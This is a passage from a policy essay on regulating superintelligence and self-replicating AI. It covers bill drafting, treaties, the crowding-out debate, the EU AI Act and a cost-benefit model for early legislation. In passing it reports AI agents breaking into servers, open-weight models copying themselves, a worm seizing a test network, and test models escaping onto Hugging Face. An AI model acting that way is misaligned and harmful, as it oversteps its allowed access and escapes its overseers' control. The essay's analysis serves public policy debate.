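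The closest thing to a legal definition of superintelligence is the first precursor trait, the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. This is a poor legal line. It is unclear whether doubling the speed of progress, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic in November, would count as "greatly" accelerating it. "Automate" has no threshold, so a program that schedules experiments overnight might qualify.

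A narrow bill could do better by regulating how companies work instead of what their models can do. For example, it might forbid a company to let AI systems design and start the training of a more capable successor unless named employees had reviewed and approved the run. Inspectors could check compliance from records, and engineers could still use AI to write code. The obvious way to evade the rule is to have a manager approve every run without reviewing it. ControlAI's draft already addresses this with a test of whether human involvement is more than nominal. Borrowing that test would bring back some vagueness, but courts are used to deciding whether a signature reflects a real decision.

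The government can also prepare without a ban. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability. These guidelines could later supply the definitions that a statute needs.

### A ban in one country

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, argued in September that a temporary pause is defensible but a permanent, unilateral ban is not. This distinction also matters for the definition. A crude threshold such as 10^25 operations is tolerable in a one-year pause because its mistakes end with the pause. Under a permanent ban, those mistakes would last until Congress repealed it, even as the technology became less like what the drafters had in mind.

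Some of the bill's supporters seem closer to Marcus's position than to the bill's text. Cappelletti reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which falls short of calling for a permanent ban.

Sanders and Casar accept that an American ban would not be enough. Their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and their September summary adds export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home until other countries agree to one. The argument is that if the United States stopped alone, the work would move to a country with weaker rules, and Washington would lose its influence over it.

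Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, has long argued for a treaty. The central rule in his 2023 proposal with Akash Wasil was a worldwide cap on training compute. They also called for emergency plans, whistleblower protections, and talks on an international agency to enforce the cap. Governments would largely avoid having to define superintelligence, because they would agree on an amount of compute instead. Each government would also give up less by stopping if it expected its rivals to stop too.

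Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty published with the book would cap training, restrict some research and gather AI chips in places that inspectors could monitor. In the book, they suggest that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the best graphics processors of 2024 without international supervision. Eight such chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, would need about a century to perform 10^25 operations. They set the limit this low because they expect better methods to keep reducing the computation that a dangerous system needs.

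Enforcement would begin with the chips. A few companies make the most advanced ones, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details. Large data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. Governments could register chips at the factory, track their sale and send inspectors to count them. If a country refused and carried on, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept sabotage or air strikes on its data centres as a last resort. Many readers will think such attacks more dangerous than what they are meant to prevent, particularly if the country has nuclear weapons.

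Inspectors can't tell what chips are doing by counting them, because the same machines can be used to answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Companies won't let foreign inspectors read their models' weights, so inspectors would need technology that confirms what kind of computation a data centre has performed without exposing the contents. IFP wants an American consortium of government and industry to develop it, with prize competitions, hardware for testing and the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. Inspectors seem far from being able to police hundreds of data centres, since building even one that is fully verifiable is still a goal.

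In November, Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping that the two would "do some joint guardrails". A few days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) cautions in *Trump on superintelligence* that the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Zhipu's plan is close to what Casar's skinny bill would forbid. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is more modest than a ban. A treaty would probably have to start with these measures, because neither government will rely on a prohibition that it can't check.

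Even a working treaty on chips would have little effect on self-replicating AI. It would limit who could train the next very large models, but the open-weight models that copied themselves in experiments are already on computers around the world. A program that runs on stolen servers or $55 television boxes doesn't need a data centre that anyone could inspect.

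## The argument that distant risks crowd out present harms

Even if a legislature could define superintelligence, it would need time to legislate on it. A committee that spends a month on escaped AI has a month less for chatbots that harm children or software that unfairly rejects job applicants. Critics of anticipatory law think this is a poor use of time, because today's systems are hurting identifiable people, which no superintelligence has done. Many add that companies selling current AI systems benefit from talk about future ones.

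Legislators have limited time, but it is less clear that superintelligence takes up much of it, or that they would otherwise spend that time on people AI is already harming rather than on something unrelated, such as farm subsidies. These are questions of fact, but people on both sides have mostly asserted their answers without evidence.

### From opportunity cost to a theory of power

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the law professor Calo (2017) listed the AI questions that American lawmakers ought to work on, including privacy, lost jobs and lost income tax, and left human extinction to the end. He thought the strongest argument against dwelling on extinction was that it would take lawmakers away from other valuable work. He also feared that this focus would discourage investment in research on AI's social effects.

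Calo wrote that even a remote chance of extinction might deserve some attention. He thought the chance was remote partly because of the technology of the time. He saw nothing in AI research that pointed towards matching even "a lower mammal in full", and he cited a computer scientist who compared robots to insects. That part of his case is weaker now that AI agents can break into servers by themselves. His concern about crowding out still applies, because a committee that spends a day on distant risks can't spend that day on present harms.

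A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar point, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected toll as the certain deaths of 8,000. But legislators can't use this arithmetic to divide their time between distant risks and present harms, because nobody can measure a chance that small, and people can always imagine a disaster big enough to outweigh any present harm.

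In a 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy showed how the diversion might work. The voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies that summer applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which exempted every model then on sale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licences for future models when he testified to Congress, but dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also worried that fear of superintelligence would move decisions into security bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups are not represented.

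O'Sullivan (2025), in the Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, thinks the diversion is deliberate. He argues that AI companies present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires a lot of money and little regulation. Meanwhile, he says, people stop discussing Amazon warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by surveillance software. He believes regulators have followed the companies' lead, citing Britain's AISI and President Biden's 2023 executive order, whose strictest duties concerned the largest models.

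The executive order is a weak example. President Trump revoked all of it in January 2025, including its provisions on civil rights and labour as well as those on large models. AISI is a better example. When the British government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias. But in the same announcement, the government set up a team to study present harms from crimes committed with AI, including fraud and the production of child abuse images.

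In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) says he doesn't think OpenAI or Anthropic can build a superintelligence, but he thinks their belief in it makes them reckless now. He compares OpenAI's July hacking tests to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. If he is right, pursuing the distant goal causes harm now, and legislators have a reason to take an interest in it even if nobody ever reaches it. Newport wants the government to intervene, which it could do by regulating how companies run their tests, without mentioning superintelligence.

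### What companies gain from the talk

Investors have reason to pay more for a company whose product may soon improve itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses the claims about self-improvement alongside Anthropic's plan to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic commissioned METR's November estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published version, saying that it might help competitors, so investors can't check it.

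Companies may also get rules that suit them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. A limit on future systems places little burden on a company today. Klonick (2026) had already warned in July, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face break-in was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

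The companies' response to actual bills complicates this argument. OpenAI opposed a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it. In August 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for the most advanced models. The industry would not need to spend so much on stopping AI bills if fear of superintelligence reliably produced the laws it wanted.

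So a company may gain from talk of superintelligence, from voluntary promises, and perhaps from licences that keep out new competitors, but it would lose a great deal from a ban with prison terms. Suspicion of companies' motives is therefore a better argument against weak measures than against strong ones. Nor does it show that the danger is imaginary, since companies can also profit from warnings about real dangers. Legislators can discount what companies say about their own products and give more weight to groups that don't sell models, such as Palisade Research and the Toronto team that built the worm.

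### AI as normal technology

A legislator who puts off dealing with superintelligence is betting that there will be time later. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest argument for that bet in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades.

They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. In Narayanan's slides, for example, the method is the language model, the product is an AI code editor, and early use is individuals making simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit. When factories first got electricity, many owners simply replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and productivity barely improved. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their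 factories around small motors on each machine, which they would have had to do even if the motors had been better.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give a modern example of slow adoption: air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. They conclude that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and that policy should therefore concentrate on deployment.

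Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience to restriction. Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by securing computers against attacks by people or AI. Restriction means trying to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They object that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread, so restrictions would require ever more intrusive enforcement. They add that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, making those companies more powerful and their failures more damaging.

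None of this is an argument against regulating present harms. In Jotwell, which reviews new legal scholarship, an admiring reviewer points out that their argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. People who think AI is abnormal can also support resilience. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that gradual early effects make AI like earlier technologies, but says their policy conclusions may be correct anyway, because slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is not normal.

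The two authors have changed their emphasis since 2025. In the guide, they wrote that they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse harms, such as chatbots flattering users into delusions, which had surprised most observers. They also admitted they could have said more about recursive self-improvement. At the time, they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology.

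By July 2026 Narayanan was attaching a condition to the whole framework. In a lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he told machine learning researchers that it holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement (Narayanan 2026). He was not very worried about that. But in September he called a closed loop of AI improving AI without human oversight "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence or compute thresholds. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, so a rule against it would be anticipatory law. It would also be close to the "skinny bill" that Casar now wants.

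Programming is good evidence for their view that capability differs from impact. Narayanan notes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't contradict this, since models can improve quickly while hospitals and courts take years to change how they work.

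Other events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the framework. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so the harm came before deployment in the usual sense. Defenders could say that giving agents a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, but the law would then have to cover much of what happens inside a laboratory, which is what supporters of frontier rules want.

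Self-spreading programs avoid most of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A hospital takes years to adopt a new system because it has to train staff, sign contracts and satisfy regulators. A worm spreads without anyone's permission, and the one in Toronto took over most of its test network within a week. Resilience is a sensible response to such programs, but if institutions adapt as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, many will also be slow to build it, which is a reason to start early.

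The guide also claims that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of training a system to pursue what its developers intend. Control here means limiting the damage a system can do, whatever its goals, and the guide describes it as not particularly hard. OpenAI's July failure partly supports this, since the company already had monitoring software but hadn't used it on those tests. Even if control is technically easy, companies may not use it unless the law requires them to.

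Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, an essay of more than 13,000 words. It offers a middle ground between security specialists and the AI safety community, which has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. The essay's length suggests that they don't consider the incidents a distraction.

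### Whether one fear displaces another

If talk of extinction crowds out other worries, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias or misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

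Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

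The table shows how reading about extinction changed the average rating. A dash means that the comparison does not apply to that experiment.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
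| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

"Uncertain" means that the change could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of tests they ran. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third one. In the first experiment, reading about extinction even made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. In the third, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

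This is good evidence against one version of the crowding-out claim, that frightening stories make the public forget present harms. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a participant could rate every danger highly, while a committee chair has to choose which bill gets a hearing. The participants also read only a few headlines, whereas a real news cycle lasts for weeks.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern about AI rises when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest this is partly because people avoid thinking about their own death. If so, voters are unlikely to be drawing attention away from present harms, and any crowding out would have to happen among officials, donors and journalists.

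Calo worried about funding, but at least one prominent group continued to receive it. In August 2023, a few months after AI leaders signed a widely reported statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. One organisation's grants can't show what happened to funding across the whole field.

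### What legislatures took up in 2025 and 2026

Congress has enacted a law against one present harm from AI but none of the superintelligence bills. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to let victims of such fakes sue. If superintelligence were using up legislators' time, the pattern should have been closer to the reverse, with bills on children, jobs and fraud stalling while bills on the most advanced AI went through.

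California's governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on several AI bills in the autumn of 2025, with mixed results:

| Bill | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety and reporting duties for developers of the most advanced models | Signed |
| SB 243 | Safeguards for chatbots that act as companions | Signed |
| AB 1064 | Stricter limits on companion chatbots for children | Vetoed |
| SB 7 | Human oversight when software helps to discipline or dismiss workers | Vetoed |

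Newsom signed the bill on advanced AI and vetoed the bills on children and jobs. That outcome fits the crowding-out argument, but his objections had nothing to do with superintelligence. He thought the children's bill might end up keeping minors off AI tools altogether and the jobs bill was too broad. He had also vetoed the previous year's bill on catastrophic risks.

The critics have better evidence from Europe. The European Union's duties for the largest general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules for AI used in hiring, credit and other decisions about people's lives. This fits the critics' prediction, but the Commission proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready and it wanted to reduce the burden on business. That August, Colorado had also postponed its law against discrimination by AI,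 after businesses complained about the cost. Ordinary lobbying seems to explain these delays better than fear of superintelligence does.

In one sentence of its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised both binding rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. By the end of 2025, Parliament had passed the deepfake offence, but the government had not introduced a bill on powerful models.

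Some of the politicians most worried about advanced AI also work on present harms. Within about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, Senator Josh Hawley co-sponsored the testing bill S.2938, a bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors, and a bill to make companies report jobs lost to AI. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill on AI fraud in November 2025 and later the "kill switch" bill. These examples suggest that concern about one AI problem often spreads to others. They don't show that Congress has time to pass all these bills, since introducing a bill takes little effort.

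The two camps have also opposed the same proposal, a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. It would have blocked many rules on chatbots and deepfakes as well as rules on advanced models, and both child-safety campaigners and AI safety groups fought it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025.

The critics have more reason to complain about the autumn of 2026. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the conversation about AI in September, after the Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Those offices have limited staff, and some of their other cases have probably had to wait.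 But even if the headlines were about extinction, the offices are investigating a break-in that has already happened at a company, which is a present harm.

On the available record, bills on present harms have done at least as well as bills on frontier AI, and when they failed, the recorded objections were mostly about cost and breadth. Talk of superintelligence may still have delayed some bills without leaving a trace, and nobody can observe what legislatures would have done without it.

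### Measures that serve both aims

Baum argued in 2016 that governments could address both present harms and distant risks. He proposed a shift in the AI field's norms towards benefiting society, research on preventing harmful side effects, and closer links between governments and AI experts. The research would be useful for both kinds of risk, since a military drone that kills civilians and a future stock-trading superintelligence that attacks people would both cause harm while pursuing another goal. Baum worried that high salaries in industry kept experts out of government, and Calo added that a state without its own experts has to rely on what companies tell it.

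A more specific measure, legal protection for outside testers, would serve both aims. Suppose a researcher suspects that a hiring tool ranks applicants with foreign names lower. She could send it a thousand pairs of invented applications, identical except for the name, but this would probably break the tool's terms of use. Calo lists trade secret law, the anti-hacking statute and copyright law among the actual or perceived barriers to such work. The Supreme Court narrowed the anti-hacking statute in 2021, but the company that runs the tool can still close her account. A colleague faces the same obstacle if he wants to use his own network to test whether a travel agent's AI would break into other computers.

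One law could protect both. It could forbid companies from suing registered researchers or cutting off their access, provided the researchers use invented data, leave other people's machines alone, and report their findings to the company before publishing. Some criminals would try to register, so someone would have to check applicants, and companies would have to tolerate more probing of their systems. But legislators could pass the law without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible.

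A duty to keep records would also serve both aims. The law could require anyone who runs an AI agent for business to record who started it, what instructions it received, and what it did on other people's systems. If a bank's agent wrongly froze a customer's account, the customer could use the record to find out why. If a travel agency's agent copied itself to an architecture firm's server, the agency's record would show when and where the copy went, unless the agent had altered the record. The record would be much less useful after that, because the copy would have no operator to record what it did.

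Records create a privacy problem because an agent's instructions may include medical or financial details. The law could reduce the problem by requiring operators to keep a full list of the agent's actions but delete customers' messages after a short time, though investigators would lose some evidence.

### Where the aims conflict

The choice is harder with rules on open-weight models. O'Shaughnessy warned that requiring a licence to train an advanced model would make it difficult for open-source developers and small businesses to compete. Requiring a licence to publish weights would have a similar effect.

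Suppose a legislature required such a licence for any model that can break into a server and install a copy of itself there. The rule would cover future models like the Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade's experiments, and people who write worms would have fewer such models to use. But a hospital may want an open-weight model so that patients' records never leave its own computers, and a researcher may need the weights to find out why a model treats some groups worse than others. If they couldn't download one, many hospitals and researchers would have to depend on the large companies whose power O'Sullivan already considers excessive.

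Careful drafting can't remove this conflict, because the hospital and the author of a worm both want a model that no outside company can watch or switch off. A legislature could reduce the conflict by requiring a delay of a few months between testing a model and publishing its weights, so that defenders could use the model to find and repair security flaws first. The hospital would have to wait for its model, but the worm's author would find fewer easy targets.

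## The argument about timing

People who agree that an escaped AI could do great harm may still disagree about when to legislate. Chesterman (2023) thinks that for emerging technologies the real question is "not whether to regulate, but when". David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in 1980 why that question is hard to answer. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

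For example, Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that people put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Scientists didn't work out how exhaust fumes turned into smog over Los Angeles until the 1950s, and by then the city depended on driving.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. That advice also applies to laws. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating a dangerous organism. They resumed the experiments under strict laboratory rules, which the US government relaxed over the following years as experience accumulated.

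Parson treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, and finds that strong control can make up for weak knowledge. Engineers could not reliably calculate the chance of a reactor accident, but there were few reactors and competent organisations ran them, so regulators could demand several layers of protection without knowing which one would matter. Similarly, only a few companies can train the largest AI models. Small open-weight models are more like the $200 gene-editing kits that worry Parson. He thinks that once thousands of hobbyists have such kits, a government has to intervene earlier, in the research itself, or "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine". An open-weight model is easy to control only until its developer publishes the weights.

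### The AI Act, from first draft to postponement

The European Union faced both halves of the dilemma with its AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, proposed in April 2021, based duties mainly on what people used an AI system for. Software for hiring or welfare decisions was high-risk and had to meet strict requirements, while chatbots were subject only to light transparency rules. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) describes a "significant hole" in the draft, which did not address general-purpose models. These have no single use, and other companies build them into thousands of products.

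ChatGPT's popularity after OpenAI released it in November 2022 surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). But member states were already debating general-purpose systems before the release, according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date*. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* recounts that member states agreed in late 2022 that providers of such systems should have some duties, and that the European Parliament proposed separate rules for the models themselves in June 2023.

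France, Germany and Italy then tried to turn the law back towards regulating uses. A group of companies including Apple, Google and SAP backed them, GZERO Media reports. In December 2023 the negotiators compromised on basic duties for all general-purpose models, lighter ones for open-source models and stricter ones for models that pose systemic risks.

After that, the EU had trouble applying the older part of the law. Companies with high-risk systems were supposed to use technical standards to show that they complied. The European Parliament's running timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards in October 2026, after the EU had postponed the rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six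 days before many of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. Those rules now start in December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act regulates too much, writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

Those who want to wait can point out that the 2021 draft would have been out of date within two years. Those who want early law can reply that legislators agreed on rules for general-purpose models only 13 months after ChatGPT's release because they already had a bill to add them to. Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue more generally in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that amending a law is easier than writing one from nothing.

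The postponement also applied to the less futuristic part of the act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the duties for the most advanced models, which cover risks including loss of human control, became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Companies are still waiting for the rules on hiring software. One likely reason for the difference is that the Commission had a code of practice for the large models, which took the place of the missing standards. So the history is better evidence that detailed technical rules take a long time than that rules about advanced AI come too early.

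### What a law costs when it comes early

The most obvious drawback of regulating early is that people may lose benefits. In 2017 Elon Musk told American governors that AI was a rare case in which regulation had to come before the harm. Reason's *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle* replied that he was recommending the precautionary principle, the idea that people should not do things with uncertain and possibly dangerous consequences, which it summarized as "Never do anything for the first time". It warned that regulators worried about superintelligence would slow down much less capable systems that could drive cars, diagnose illnesses and translate.

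Such losses are hard to see because nobody can identify the patients a delayed product would have saved. Parson's figures on electricity suggest how large they can be. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010, while the Chernobyl disaster may eventually kill about 4,000. Parson regards the control of nuclear risk as a success but accepts that it may include too much precaution. Where strict rules prevented a reactor from being built and a coal plant ran instead, more people probably died.

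An early law may also be designed for the wrong technology. Rachel Lomasky, who works in AI, argued in 2018 that it was "far too soon" to make policy on AI (Cato Unbound's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives*). She thought general intelligence was so far away that people could hardly tell what form it would take. Progress has been faster than she expected, but her point about form has held up better, since the Commission's experts still failed to foresee the importance of general-purpose models three years later. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions early attempts to regulate cyberspace as another case of rules that reached too far.

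Large companies may gain from early rules because much of the cost of complying is fixed. An audit that costs €500,000 takes a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns €5 million a year, but a negligible share of the revenue of one that earns €100 billion. Some evidence for this comes from privacy law. Garrett Johnson and his co-authors found that in the week after the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, which benefited Google and Facebook. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, except in advertising. A legislature can limit this problem by exempting small companies, but the exemption would also cover a small company with a dangerous model.

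### What a law costs when it comes late

Late regulation worked for cars because the air recovered once engines became cleaner. Parson says such cases count as successes only if nature is forgiving enough, without sudden collapses or irreversible damage. Some AI harms can also be remedied afterward. A company can compensate a wrongly rejected job applicant or reopen the application. But a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a law can't undo a death caused by a hospital's computer failure.

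Delay also gives companies and their customers time to become attached to the way things are. Parson describes a related argument by Donald Ludwig and his colleagues that when nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure leads governments to assume the number is high. Legislators face the same temptation when they are uncertain about advanced AI, because the people who profit from optimistic assumptions are easier to identify than the people who would suffer if those assumptions were wrong.

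Courts can't fully make up for a late statute, because some defendants will be too poor to pay full damages. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, argues that this weakens the incentive to take care, so governments need to set safety rules in advance. Suppose a safeguard costs €100,000 and reduces the chance of a €100 million loss from 2% to 1%. It saves society €1 million on average. But an operator with assets of €2 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it only €20,000 on average, and a rational operator wouldn't buy it.

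### A simple model

The two kinds of cost can go into one calculation. Let h be the chance in any one year that some bad scenario occurs, and let n be the number of years by which a late law would follow an early one. The chance of getting through all n years without the scenario is (1 − h)^n, so the chance that it arrives during the delay is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

With h = 2% and n = 4, P is 7.8%. With h = 5%, it is 18.5%.

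The early law is worth having if P × L × s is greater than C. Here L is the loss if the scenario occurs, s is the share of that loss that the early law would prevent and existing law would not, and C is the cost of having the law early. The table shows the value of an early law when the loss is 1,000, in any unit, and the delay is four years.

| Yearly chance (h) | Chance during the delay (P) | Value of a law that prevents 20% | Value of a law that prevents 2% |
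|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 7.8% | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 18.5% | 37.1 | 3.7 |

If having the law early costs 5, a yearly chance of 2% justifies the more effective law three times over but does not justify the less effective one. At that yearly chance, the law has to prevent at least 6.4% of the loss to be worth its cost. Two legislators could therefore agree completely on how dangerous AI is and still vote differently because one expects the law to work and the other doesn't.

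A delay of four years is realistic. Three years and eight months passed between ChatGPT's release and the date the Commission could enforce duties on the most advanced models. The high-risk rules will have taken six years and eight months from proposal to application, if the EU doesn't postpone them again. Over that period, a yearly chance of 2% gives a total chance of 12.6%.

Most people in this dispute disagree about only one or two of the numbers. Cal Newport doubts that companies can build a superintelligence, which implies that h is close to zero for any scenario that requires one. His doubt hardly affects h for a self-spreading program of ordinary intelligence, though L would be smaller in that case. Narayanan and Kapoor want to reduce L by making society more resilient, and they think restrictions on models would have a low s and a high C. The argument that a person is always behind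 the machine is about s, because a new law adds little if courts can already reach that person. Daniel Castro's list of lost medical and economic benefits is about C. Yudkowsky and Soares think h is high and L is everyone's life, and with those numbers almost any law that might work is worth passing.

The model treats h as constant, although h probably rises as AI systems improve. It also assumes that a law does no harm apart from its cost. If a strict law moved research to a country with weaker safeguards, s could be negative, and then a higher chance of disaster would be a reason not to pass the law.

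### What forecasters expect

Nobody can observe h, so legislators have to rely on forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports when they expect AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

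A legislator could use the experts' answer to estimate h roughly. If an event has an even chance of happening within 24 years and its yearly chance is constant, that yearly chance is about 2.8%, or 10.9% over four years. These figures give the chance of reaching the milestone, which may not lead to disaster. If one in ten such systems escaped control and did great damage, h would be about 0.3%, and the more effective law in the table would no longer pay for itself. The forecast is also less relevant to programs that merely copy themselves, which need far less ability.

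*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another group of forecasters reported that its expected dates had become slightly earlier.

People inside the industry expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap*, a set of surveys Anthropic published in October 2026, found that 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mostly about the future. Employees see unreleased models, which should make their forecasts better, but they also chose to work at an AI company and may profit from its success. Neither figure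 measures how likely people think a disaster is.

In Murphy and colleagues' data, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. This disagreement is not a good reason to wait. Suppose half the experts put h at 0.1% and half at 5%, and a legislator can't tell which half is right. The average chance over four years is then 9.5%, and the law that prevents 20% of the loss is worth about 19, well above its cost. The legislator would need to be quite confident that the lower estimate was right to justify waiting.

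### What waiting teaches

The best reason to wait is that a later law may be much better. Take a ten-year period with h at 2%. A clumsy law that prevents 2% of the loss throughout the period is worth 3.7. If legislators instead waited two years and passed a law that prevented 20%, it would be worth 28.7 over the remaining eight years. Passing the clumsy law first and replacing it after two years would add less than 1, which would not justify a cost of 5.

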